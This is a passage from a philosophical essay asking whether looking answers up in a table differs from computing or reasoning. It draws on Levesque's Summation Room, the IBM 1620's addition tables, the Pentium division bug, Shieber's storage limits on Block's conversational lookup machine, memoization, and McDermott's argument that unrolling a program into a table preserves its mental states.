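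Someone could object that this allowance applies to an improved book, which the person doesn't have. The book in the room, like Book A, covers only 10²⁰⁰ lists, and it pairs each with the same answer as Book A does. Someone who follows its instructions exactly will be stuck if there are twenty-one numbers on the sheet.

To handle a twenty-first number, Book A would need 10²¹⁰ entries, and somebody who can already add would have to supply the new ones. Book B would need a new word in place of "twenty", but no new sums. The same change would be enough for fifty numbers. With two hundred, a column could add up to more than 999, so PROC2 would need another digit and another read of the table, but the table itself would stay the same. Book B's author wrote a hundred small sums and some instructions without considering any particular list, so the book is already general within its limits, and calling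 it general is a courtesy only for lists beyond them.

Levesque's examples don't show that generality makes a process a calculation, because in them generality always occurs together with composition, which means feeding the result of one lookup into the next. Everyone he counts as adding does this, and no one else does. A slip of paper could give instructions for only the list 47, 38 and 65: look up 7 and 8, keep the 5, carry the 1, look up 5 and 5, and so on. Someone who follows it reaches 150 through intermediate results, and so computes it, but has not learned to add. Generality is a good reason to say that someone knows how to add, but whether they computed a particular answer seems to depend on how they reached it.

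### Does this answer Searle?

Levesque also claims that no feasible book could produce the right sums without teaching addition. He rules out calculators and phone calls. Nobody can store all the answers, so the method has to split the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results. He says people would call any method that does this and works for every list addition, however odd it was. They already treat multiplication this way. The method taught in schools takes roughly n² steps, up to a constant factor, to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 1962, Karatsuba and Ofman published a very different method, whose steps grow only as n to the power log₂ 3 (about 1.58). Everybody accepts that it is multiplication. Levesque asks why, if no book can fake a sum, we should think one could fake an open-ended conversation in Chinese, which is far more complex.

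The claim about addition is plausible, though Levesque supports it with examples and doesn't prove it. The step from there to Chinese is harder to accept. By Levesque's own account, the person with Book B can add without knowing that the marks are numbers. Searle could agree, because he described a man who works out suitable Chinese replies without knowing what they are about, and he says in the same paper that his adding machine understands nothing. Levesque needs understanding Chinese to be like adding, a skill that people can have without any idea of what they are doing, and the Summation Room gives no reason to believe that. It does give a good reason to believe the more modest claim that the user of Book B carries out a calculation even though every step that combines two digits is a lookup.

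### A machine whose rules are a table

A Turing machine has the same structure. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states and scans one square of its tape. Turing (1936) calls the state and the scanned symbol together the configuration, and the configuration determines what the machine does. It may write or erase a symbol, move one square to the left or right, and change its state. One can therefore write out everything there is to know about how a particular machine works as a table with a row for each configuration. The following six rows describe a machine that adds one to a binary number, starting at the leftmost digit:

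| State | Symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine moves right past all four digits until it reaches a blank. It then changes to the state "carry" and turns back. It replaces the last 1 with 0, replaces the next 1 with 0, replaces the 0 after that with 1, and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. This takes eight reads of the table. The machine reads the final 1 twice, leaving it alone while seeking and changing it while carrying, because its state is different each time.

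Each row gives only the next step, not a sum, and the same six rows work for binary numbers of any length. Relying on a table does not by itself make a process mere retrieval, because every Turing machine relies on one, and mathematicians mainly define computing as what Turing machines do.

### The computer that couldn't add

The IBM 1620, a small scientific computer of the 1960s, was close to a hardware version of Book B. Columbia University's history of computing explains that it was nicknamed CADET, for "Can't Add, Doesn't Even Try", because it used lookup tables instead of the usual adding circuits. According to IBM's manual (1965), memory positions 00300 to 00399 held an Add table of a hundred single digits, some of them flagged to show a carry. The machine formed the address of each entry from the two digits it had to add.

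The manual works through 185 + 52. The machine takes the ones digits, 5 and 2, puts 003 in front of them, and goes to position 00352, where it finds 7. For the tens digits, 8 and 5, it goes to 00385 and finds 3 with a carry flag. The hundreds digits are 1 and 0. The carry from the second lookup changes the position of the third by raising the 0 to 1, so the machine goes to 00311 instead of 00310 and finds 2. The answer is 237.

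To subtract, the 1620 used the same hundred entries after replacing the digits of the number being subtracted with their complements. To multiply, it looked up entries in a second table and added them using the first. For 12 × 12, it read 04, 02, 02 and 01 from the Multiply table and added them in the proper columns to get 0144.

IBM warned programmers not to alter the tables, since this could cause incorrect arithmetic. But Snyder (2021), in *IBM 1620*, a message to a mailing list, recalls that about fifty years earlier a colleague who wanted to process telemetry replaced the decimal tables with octal ones, so that the machine calculated in base eight. For 23 + 37, the machine would still start at 00337, but it would find 2 with a carry instead of 0 with a carry. The next entry is 6 in both systems, so the answer changes from 60 to 62 without the colleague having to enter that answer anywhere.

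The nickname is a good joke, but if the 1620 couldn't add, neither can a person who remembers that 8 and 5 make 13.

### Five gaps in the Pentium

A much larger accident made the step table in Intel's Pentium processor famous. The processor, released in 1993, divides by a version of long division. At each step it chooses one digit of the quotient, subtracts that many times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies what is left by four, because it works in base four. It chooses the digit by looking up the first few binary digits of the remainder and the divisor in a table with 2,048 entries. The digit can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the negative digits let the chip correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large.

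Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, writes the step as

pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd),

where d is the divisor, pₖ is the current remainder and qₖ is the digit from the table. His example is 1.875 divided by 1. The table gives 2, which is a little too much and leaves −0.125, or −0.5 after multiplying by four. For −0.5 the table gives −1, which leaves 0.5, or 2 after multiplying. The table then gives 2, and nothing is left. The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16, which is 1.875.

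Later digits can correct only small errors in earlier ones. The digits still to come can add at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. On the faulty chips, five table entries that should have been 2 were 0. A division that reached one of them had a remainder just under the limit. The chip subtracted nothing and multiplied by four, which left a remainder around ten times the divisor, too large for any later digits to correct.

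In October 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found that his Pentium chip gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. The best-known example of the error is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, for which the chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, estimates that the five gaps in the Pentium's table spoiled about 2.3 × 10²¹ different divisions of numbers in double precision, the format that most scientific programs use. In a table that stored the answer to every division, a missing entry would spoil only one. Pratt also sorted 9,915 errors from a smaller range of numbers by the gap that caused them, and each gap accounted for between 1,070 and 3,149. *Core Technologies* (1995) lists other instructions, including those for remainders, that were potentially at risk because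 they relied on the same table or on the division instruction.

Even so, only about one random division in nine billion went wrong, which is surprising given that five of the 2,048 entries are bad. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it in the table, and can reach that lower entry in time only by certain routes. The divisor must also have six ones in a row at a particular place in its binary form. Whether the chip reads a bad entry therefore depends on which entries it has read before, as one would expect if each lookup helps to determine the next.

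Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving the entries out when engineers copied the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), whose author read the table off the silicon under a microscope, argues that the table was already wrong before it was copied, because someone had used the wrong boundary line to calculate it. By this account, sixteen entries were missing, but eleven of them did no harm because no division ever reached them. Pratt had suspected a misplaced boundary in 1995. Intel fixed the table by filling every unused entry above and below the boundary with a 2, so that no division could reach an empty entry.

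The microscope also showed that the chip used 112 rows of transistors instead of storing the 2,048 entries one by one. Each row responded to a pattern in the incoming digits, and a single row could cover 64 entries. A first layer of circuits tested for the patterns, and a second layer combined the results into a digit. No transistor corresponded to a missing entry. What an engineer would call one lookup was itself a short computation, and the whole division was a long computation made of such lookups. Finding a lookup in a process therefore does not show that the process only retrieves its answer.

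## The size of tables and the compactness of rules

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argues that it is practically impossible for a machine to have enough parts to act sensibly in every situation life might present. He calls reason a universal instrument that serves in all kinds of circumstances, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. In effect, he pictured a machine with one part per case, like an answer table with one entry per question. He was wrong that machines have to work this way, since Levesque's pamphlet covers 10²⁰⁰ lists of numbers with a hundred small sums. But his point about quantity still applies to machines that do work this way, and several writers have used it to argue that nothing small enough to exist could hold a long conversation by looking up its replies.

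In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a world that builds calculators on Descartes's plan. People there can add but don't know how they do it. Experts store sums in pocket calculators one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred, so anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. The proposed remedies include storing more sums, building a machine that learns them from sets of apples or from the Web, and waiting for hardware as powerful as the brain, but nobody tries to discover how addition works.

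An addition table for the numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries. Extending it to 1,000 would bring the total to 1,002,001, so ten times the range takes about a hundred times the typing. A calculator that collected its sums from the Web wouldn't need typists, but it would need just as much storage. Yudkowsky remarks that a real processor can add large numbers because it treats each one as an ordered structure of 32 bits, or binary digits, rather than as a label without parts.

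### How fast a table grows

An input of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A table of *m*-bit answers needs *m* × 2ⁿ bits if each entry's position shows which input it belongs to, as in the list of 10,000 products. If the table also stores the keys, it needs (*n* + *m*) × 2ⁿ bits.

For the sum of two 32-bit numbers, the input has *n* = 64 bits and the output has *m* = 33, so the table takes about 6 × 10²⁰ bits, or 76 million terabytes. A simple adding circuit, which carries from column to column, needs five logic gates per column, or 160 for 32-bit numbers. Moving to 64-bit numbers doubles the circuit to 320 gates but makes the table about 36 billion billion times larger.

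Small functions don't show this gap. The table for "exclusive or" has four one-bit entries, and the algorithm for it has four operations.

### Most functions have no short method

Some functions cannot be computed by any program much smaller than their table. Shannon showed this with a counting argument that goes back to *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). A function that takes *n* bits and returns one has a table of 2ⁿ entries, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 16 functions of two bits and more than four billion of five.

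There are far fewer small circuits than possible tables. To specify a gate, one chooses its type and the gates that feed it. The lecture notes *Tight bounds for circuits and counting arguments* give at most 3*s*² + *n* choices for each gate in a circuit with *s* gates and *n* input bits, so there are fewer than 2^(3*s* log₂ *s*) such circuits. If *s* is 2ⁿ/4*n*, there are fewer than 2^(¾ × 2ⁿ) circuits, a tiny share of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible tables. With 20 input bits, the table has about a million entries, and fewer than one function in 10⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ has a circuit of 13,000 or fewer gates.

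Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state the sharper results in notes for a course on circuits. Almost all functions of *n* bits need roughly 2ⁿ/*n* gates, and Lupanov proved in 1965 that roughly 2ⁿ/*n* gates are always enough. For 20 bits that is about 52,000 gates, while the table has about a million entries. But specifying where each wire comes from takes around *n* bits, so a written description of the circuit is about as long as the table, or longer.

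Addition and parity are therefore rare exceptions. Computing parity, which means checking whether a row of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones, takes only *n* − 1 exclusive-or gates. A method can be far smaller than the table only if the answers follow a pattern that the method can use, and the counting argument doesn't help find that pattern.

### Tables for conversation

Block estimates the size of his own machine while considering an objection to it. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

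McDermott counts the inputs a judge could type. With 95 characters available and up to 500 characters per turn, there are about 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. He then limits the judge to 10,000 common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation, and estimates that 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs remain. He expects about fifty exchanges in an hour and gives the total as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. Since 367 × 50 is 18,350, the total should be about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

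Block suggests ways to save space, such as holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. He also expects programmers to find tricks that reduce the memory needed without making the machine any smarter, though he concedes they would only postpone the explosion. McDermott examines one such trick. The table needs a separate set of branches for every name a judge might give, even though the branches differ only in the name. A programmer could merge them by adding a register, a storage location where the machine saves the name so it can copy it later.

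McDermott rules out registers, because a machine that uses them no longer has an exhaustive table. Registers also make the machine less simple than Block supposes, because the stored name is an intermediate result and the machine can repeat a name that nobody listed. Merging the branches for names would eliminate only a very small fraction of the 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. McDermott says nobody has proposed a realistic way to shrink the table substantially without doing serious research on language and knowledge.

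### What the universe could store

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimates that the largest lookup table the universe could store would cover less than a minute of spoken conversation. He assumes that each cube one Planck length wide (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) could store one bit. This gives the universe a capacity of at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Each further bit of information from the interrogator doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so the table is full after log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 670, bits. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter, so 670 bits amount to about 670 characters, or 140 words.

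Errors in the estimate of the universe's storage capacity hardly affect this result. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still cover only 4,000 characters of conversation, or about four minutes of talk. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the true capacity is much lower, around 10¹²⁰ bits, because a region's surface area, not its volume, limits how much information it can hold.

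Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, adds that an entry is useless if it is too far away for a signal from it to arrive before the test ends. For a spherical store of radius *r*, the longest test is

t = log₂(αr³) / β,

where αr³ is the number of bits in the store and β is the rate at which speech conveys information, about 16.7 bits per second. A supplement to the paper works out several cases:

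| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Universe, one bit per Planck-sized cube | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, ten times as wide | 37.2 seconds |
| Only the part from which light can arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with the surface-area limit | 18.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Shieber's blog post *…"blockhead" argument…* gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", but only the one of these stores with a realistic density has a limit that short.

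### The argument from size

These figures support an argument about any system that converses well:

1. An answer table for a conversation of even a few minutes would need more storage than any physical system has.
2. This system has replied sensibly to remarks that a judge picked at random from all the possible ones.
3. So it could probably have replied sensibly to most of the others.
4. So it can answer more remarks than it could store answers for, and it must use some structure that the answers share.

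The third step is necessary because someone who knew the judge's remarks in advance could store suitable replies on a sheet of paper. Shieber uses statistics to estimate, from a random sample, what share of all possible sequences of remarks a system can handle. If a system can handle at most half of them, its chance of handling more than three-quarters of *k* random ones is below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. The step is weaker when the questions aren't random, as in the "cooked demo" Shieber mentions, where a questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared.

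The same reasoning applies to people. Aaronson (2011) writes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even if each synapse could hold a complete reply, the brain could store replies only to remarks containing up to about 46 bits of information. That is nine words at Shieber's rate, so people can't be conversing by looking up replies in a table.

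The storage has to include everything the system can consult. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which is small but gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is at the other end. The conclusion is also limited, because the shared structure could be of any kind. A program that answers "I see" to everything is compact and needs no table, since its replies follow the simplest possible pattern, but they soon stop being sensible.

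### Does impossibility matter?

None of this affects Block's case against a definition of intelligence, because that case requires only that the table be logically possible. He also considers a weaker claim, that the link between intelligence and sensible replies is a law of psychology. He answers that limits on storage come from physics, and physics could be different while human psychology stayed the same. In such a world the table could exist and the supposed law would be false. He adds that matter may be infinitely divisible in our own universe, so the tapes might fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter can be divided.

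A behaviourist could instead redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by some means that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had described avoiding that explosion as the task of intelligence. Block answers that the new definition gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition, however minimal, on the internal process that produces the replies.

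He also finds "averts" ambiguous. If postponing the explosion for long enough counts, his machine, or a hybrid of stored trees and tricks, might qualify. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become hopeless on longer tasks. He regards the condition as an ad hoc fix that doesn't rule out other counterexamples. For example, his computer that tracks every particle in someone's body could simulate another year by solving the same equations again, with no explosion.

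Shieber grants that Block is right in principle. He proposes a similar condition, that storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and denies that it is ad hoc. On his account, the machine seemed unintelligent because it relied on memorised replies, and the condition excludes exactly that. He agrees that the condition concerns what happens inside the machine, but argues that a judge can check it from outside, because no system in this universe could pass repeated tests of a minute or more by memorising all its replies.

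This seems right, but it doesn't refute Block's main claim, because Block's claim is about what makes a reply intelligent and Shieber's is about what a judge can learn from replies. Shieber's figures also resolve half of the dilemma, since an answer table can postpone the explosion only for less than a minute. They don't apply to the hybrid, which doesn't store every reply.

### Growth rates and compression

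Aaronson argues that philosophers should pay attention to how quickly a method's resource needs grow with the length of the problem, *n*. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, multiplies the resources needed with each added bit. He considers this distinction more useful than the one between *n* steps and 2*n*, which may depend on the machine, or the one between finite and infinite, which is too coarse.

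Aaronson gives an example about prime numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Someone could try to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That phrase also describes exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would say that the number was known. Aaronson attributes the difference to mathematicians having a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no comparably fast method for the second. Similarly, he suggests that knowing Spanish partly means having an internal algorithm for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time.

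Aaronson also uses the answer table against the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that no computer could do what human mathematicians do. Even if two people exchange 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a table of suitable replies would be finite, so some computer program could in principle produce them. Anyone who thinks a computer can't pass the Turing test therefore has to argue that it would need too much time or memory. The strongest version of this claim is that no program could be much more efficient than the astronomically large table. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for it, and language models have since disproved it for five-minute tests by passing them.

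Some of Searle's critics argue that a compact program could pass only if it had representations of concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, since nothing else would explain how it could be so small. Aaronson notes that, on this view, a polynomially bounded program would be sentient because it was bounded, while an exponentially large table that gave the same replies would not be sentient. He takes no position on this, and there is a good reason for caution. Someone could attach an enormous table to the compact program and never let the program read it. The whole system would then be exponentially large, but the program would work exactly as before. Small size is evidence of how a system works, and it is hard to see why size should matter otherwise.

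Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, say that a huge lookup table computes but doesn't really solve a problem, because a solution should be elegant, efficient and self-sufficient. They don't say how efficient it has to be, so denying that the table solves the problem mostly restates the intuition about the table. They also report Ian Parberry's objection that if the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room is a table that grows exponentially with the length of the questions, nobody could find replies in it fast enough to fool the people outside.

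Dowe and Hajek, whose 1997 and 1998 papers McDermott summarises, would add to the Turing test a requirement that the program be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Yudkowsky's calculators do not compress information this way, because every sum has its own entry, while a short rule for carrying can generate them all. If Shieber is right, a long and varied test already excludes an answer table, so the extra requirement matters mainly when the test is short or the questions are predictable.

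### Ruling out a table by its length

The online post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* applies the same idea on a small scale. It describes a sealed box that contains a program of known length. An observer tries *D* different inputs, and the box gives the right output each time. A lookup table would have to store all *D* inputs and their outputs, so it must get longer with more tests, while a program that calculates the function can stay the same length. Once the shortest table that covers the tests is longer than the program in the box, the program can't be a table.

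To find the shortest table, the post replaces long inputs and outputs with short codes, using the shortest codes for the items that occur most often. The best code for an item that occurs *m* times among the 2*D* inputs and outputs has log₂(2*D*/*m*) bits. If no item occurs twice, the whole table takes 2*D* log₂ 2*D* bits.

One of the post's examples is a box that appends a thousand zeros to any string it receives. Suppose its program is 10,000 bits long. After 502 tests in which no string occurs twice, even the shortest table would be slightly too long to fit in the program. If the box gave only yes-or-no answers, in equal numbers, ruling out a table would take nearly 800 tests, because repeated outputs have shorter codes. The post therefore advises choosing inputs that should produce many different outputs.

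This bound applies only to tables that store both the input and the output of each pair. If a short formula could turn each tested input into a position in the table, the table would not need to store the inputs. It could then be about half as long, and the observer would need roughly twice as many tests.

Ruling out a table does not show which function the box computes, since another function may agree with the expected one on every input tested. It also does not show that the program never looks anything up. The post describes a program that finds the remainder when a number is divided by ten, then looks up the remainder's square in a table of ten squares. Given 347, it gets 7 and then 49. The author counts this as actually computing the function, because a program of fixed length gives the right answer for every input. One commenter objects that calculating a function is only a very good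 way of compressing its table. The author replies that the calculation and the table will behave differently on some input that the table doesn't cover.

That reply fails when the table covers every possible input, and the author accepts that there is little distinction in that case. But the two boxes for "exclusive or" are such a case, and only one of them produces intermediate results. There are only four possible inputs, so an observer can't rule out a table on the grounds that it would be too long.

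## Whether the reasoning was done when the table was made

Before anyone can look up an answer, somebody or something has to put it in the table, and that may take a lot of calculation. A reader who finds 2,146 in a table of products doesn't multiply 37 by 58, but whoever made the table probably did. Some writers think this matters for Block's machine. If a team thought about every reply beforehand, or a program worked them all out, perhaps the machine's answers express reasoning even though its search involves none.

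### The second call

The simplest case is a program that stores each answer after computing it. In *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, Michie (1968, quoted in Popplestone 1998) proposed giving every function in a program a "rule part", which calculates, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. Whenever the machine works out an answer with the rule part, it adds the answer to the table. After that it can use the rule part, the rote part or a blend of the two, whichever is most convenient. Programmers now call this memoization, and Hall (1997) describes a way to add it to existing functions without rewriting them by hand.

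Michie's example is the factorial of a number *n*, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The rule is that the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger number is that number times the factorial of the number before it. The first time someone asks for the factorial of 5, the program works through 1, 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120, and stores each result. The second time, it finds 120 in the table. If someone then asks for the factorial of 6, the program looks up 120 and multiplies it by 6 to get 720.

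The first call computes its answer, the second retrieves it, and the call for 6 does a short computation starting from a retrieved result. Arthur Samuel's checkers program gained a lot from combining retrieval and computation in this way. According to notes from Cardiff University, it stored board positions with the scores that its searches had given them. When a later search reached a stored position, the program used the old score, which gave it the benefit of a deeper search than it had time to run.

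Nothing in the second call leads from 5 to 120, so the second call doesn't reason. It does depend on reasoning, or at least calculation, that took place earlier. Suppose the rule contained a mistake during the first call and a programmer has since corrected it. The second call will still return the old, wrong answer. To explain that answer, one has to go back to the first call, much as one has to go back to the author to explain a mistake in a printed proof. (People who remember a conclusion often remember some of the reasons too, so their case is more complicated.)

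Michie also imagines a person who works out highest common factors by a rule and keeps the answers in a card index. Suppose this person retires and leaves the cards to a successor who never learned the rule. The successor gives the same answers as long as there is a card for the question. It is natural to say that the first person did the mathematics and that the successor, like Block's machine, only passes on the answers.

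### Where a good table comes from

In the Read the Sequences essay that explained precomputed multiplication, Yudkowsky imagines replacing a human brain with a giant lookup table of all its possible inputs and outputs. He asks where the table came from, since one that matches a human brain is extremely improbable. He is writing about consciousness, but the question applies to reasoning too.

Producing a correct table of products nearly always requires multiplication at some point, because even a small table is very unlikely to be right by chance. If someone filled in a table of 10,000 products by choosing each entry at random from the numbers 1 to 10,000, the chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰.

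Yudkowsky thinks the obvious way to make the brain table is to run a computer model of a brain on every possible input. He compares a table made this way to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness without being conscious because a conscious person is at the other end of the line. A philosopher might answer that a machine could have produced every possible table at random, and someone could then have picked one that behaves like a human. Yudkowsky replies that whatever picked it was probably conscious, so the table is still like a phone, but less directly connected to a mind.

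Block had already compared his machine to a two-way radio, and he noticed a difference in timing that the phone comparison obscures. The person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering it, whereas the people who wrote the machine's replies put them all on the tape before the conversation started. Block therefore says that the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly, though he still calls both conduits for intelligence. In a comment on an online forum, NedBlock (2010) insists that using "live intelligent humans" to write the replies is the whole idea, and that the resulting machine has the intelligence of a jukebox.

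### Actors who stay ahead of the judge

McDermott accepts that a table filled by people is only a conduit, and argues that a table can come about in another way that leaves its intelligence intact. He sets three ground rules:

1. The table must be exhaustive, without registers or other tricks to save space.
2. It must not come from thinking beings who act out every possible conversation.
3. It must remain possible that some computer program correctly models a human mind, leaving consciousness aside.

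He defends the third rule by pointing out that anyone who rejects it doesn't need the table. If no program could model a mind, there would be no point in asking whether passing the test shows that a program has a mind.

McDermott's argument for the second rule begins with a single actor who takes the test by typing what Aunt Bertha would say, which is obviously cheating. He then imagines 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors, one for each remark the judge might make, who each record a reply before the judge types anything. When the judge types a remark, the machine plays back the matching reply, and the actors start again on the next remark. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. With 10⁷³⁴ actors, they can stay two remarks ahead, and with 10¹¹⁰¹ they can stay three ahead. Enough actors could record every reply before the conversation begins, and the result would be Block's table. McDermott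 sees no point in the series at which the judge stops talking to actors, so he disqualifies the table too.

McDermott quotes a similar complaint that Richard Purtill made in 1971. Purtill said that if a programmer wrote the computer's answers, the judge is only guessing which of two sets of human answers came through a computer.

McDermott does not discuss one change in the series. When the actors are three remarks ahead, whoever writes a reply has heard everything the judge said except the last three remarks. In the final version, the actors have heard nothing from the judge. This is the difference between Block's radio and his machine, and it appears at a definite point, when the last actor finishes before the first question. But it only slightly weakens the second rule, because Block and McDermott agree that the cleverness of a reply written by an actor belongs to the actor.

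### A tree of states

McDermott next looks for a table made without actors. He starts with the tree version of Block's machine, in which each remark leads to a new branch. A diagram of this tree is also a diagram of a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and its current state and next input determine its output and next state.

Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states. If it runs a good model of Aunt Bertha, it will almost certainly never be in the same state twice. A diagram of everything it might do in the hour would therefore branch like Block's tree, but it wouldn't show how the machine gets from one state to the next. A tree with 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branching points needs a different label for each, but a label can be as short as 61,000 binary digits, which is less than eight kilobytes. The digits could be arbitrary, or,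 with some more space, they could record that the judge's name is Pradeep and that the conversation is about the weather. The machine could then use these records as an ordinary program would.

If a machine's behaviour fits a tree, we can't conclude from this alone that the machine is simple, because a function is different from the method that produces it. This distinction doesn't help the case for a machine that actually searches a list of stored conversations, and McDermott has a separate argument about that kind of machine.

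### Unrolling Aunt Bertha

Compilers, which translate programs into a form the computer can run, often rewrite loops to make them faster. McDermott gives an example. As long as a counter *k* is above 0, the original program does some task A, lowers *k* by one, and starts again. The rewritten program first checks whether *k* is above 2. If it is, the program does A three times and lowers *k* by three. Otherwise it does what the original did. If *k* starts at 7, both programs do A seven times, but the original begins eight rounds and the rewritten one begins four, counting the final round, in which *k* is 0 and the program stops.

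If *k* is known to be 7 when the program is compiled, the compiler can leave out the counter and write A seven times in a row. If A is also known to mean "add 2 to the total" and the total is known to start at 0, the compiler can write 14 instead. Computer scientists call this partial evaluation, which means performing operations in advance when their inputs are already known. Copying out the loop leaves all seven additions in the finished program, while partial evaluation removes them by doing them during compilation.

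McDermott proves that a compiler could use such methods to turn a program that models Aunt Bertha for an hour into the table. The program runs in a loop. In each round it reads a remark, works out a reply with the help of a store of things it knows, and updates the store. The compiler then does the following:

1. It adds a counter for the time left, and subtracts the typing time in every round, so that the loop must end.
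2. After the instruction to read a remark, it adds a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks.
3. Within a branch, the remark and the contents of the store are both known. The compiler works out the reply and the new contents, deletes the instructions that would have done so, and leaves an instruction to print, say, "Gee, the forecast was for rain". If the program would have used a random number, the compiler draws one now.
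4. It copies the loop into every branch, with that branch's new store, and repeats the process until no time is left.
5. It rearranges all the branches into one long list. Each item checks the judge's remarks so far and prints one reply.

The final list is a lookup table with the conversation as its key. Every version gives the same replies with the same pauses. By the third ground rule, the first version may be as intelligent as Aunt Bertha, so McDermott challenges his opponents to say which step removes the intelligence. He finds no plausible candidate and concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table, though the table has a shorter life.

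McDermott also says the steps are "perfectly mindless", so that this table, unlike Block's, doesn't break the rule against actors, but this is doubtful. In step 3, the compiler has to find out how Aunt Bertha would react to each remark, and the general way to do that is to carry out the operations her program would have. If those operations amount to thinking when the program runs, it is hard to see why they wouldn't when the compiler performs them. Yudkowsky accepts this about his own table, and says making it would create an enormous number of people, some in extreme pain. McDermott could answer that his rule forbids only the thoughts of other people, and that these thoughts are Aunt Bertha's own. But then her thinking seems to have happened while the compiler was running, before the judge arrived.

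### What the compiler takes out

A series of small changes can connect two very different things. If a programmer stores one product each day in a program that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 100, the program works out nearly every answer on the first day and none after 10,000 days. Even though no single day turns it from a program that multiplies into one that looks things up, it no longer multiplies on the last day. For any particular product, the program stopped working out the answer on the exact day that product was stored.

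McDermott's challenge has the same kind of answer. In step 3, the compiler replaces the process of working out a reply with the reply itself, one branch at a time. McDermott can correctly say that the program's abilities never change, but he and Block disagree about whether abilities are all that matters.

A much smaller program shows what the compiler removes. It reads three digits, each 0 or 1, and after each one it prints 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. It keeps one digit in memory and flips it whenever it reads a 1. If the input is 1, 1, 0, it prints 1, 0, 0. The unrolled version is a table with fourteen entries, two for the possible first digits, four for the pairs and eight for the triples.

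Suppose a fault changes the stored digit from 0 to 1 just after the program has read the second digit. The program's second and third answers will both be wrong, because it uses the stored digit for both. If someone changed the table's entry for "1, 1" from 0 to 1, the entry for "1, 1, 0" would stay the same.

McDermott describes this loss himself. Aunt Bertha's program contains one record that her husband's name is Herb, and uses it whenever the name comes up. Unrolling copies "Herb" into a huge number of branches, and the compiler then throws the record away. Anyone who later wanted to change the name would have to correct the replies by hand, as with Pelczar's workbook.

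McDermott doesn't think this shows that the table has no beliefs. We can say it believes the husband is called Herb if it would reply accordingly in every conversation where the matter comes up. Behaviourists wanted to define beliefs this way, and their critics objected that the list of relevant behaviour would never end and would keep mentioning other mental states. But the list does end if the conversation lasts an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite. McDermott also says that the table can be in a state of remembering that the judge set it three arithmetic problems, but never in a state of remembering that it looked up a reply. He compares this to the way people don't remember the signals passing between parts of their brains.

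This account of belief is coherent, and it answers the complaint that only "mere dispositions" are left. It works less well as an account of reasoning. Before the compiler began, one record helped to produce many replies, and afterwards only the replies remain. A complete list of what Aunt Bertha would say need not include anything she would have used to work it out.

### Roast duck and the causes of thought

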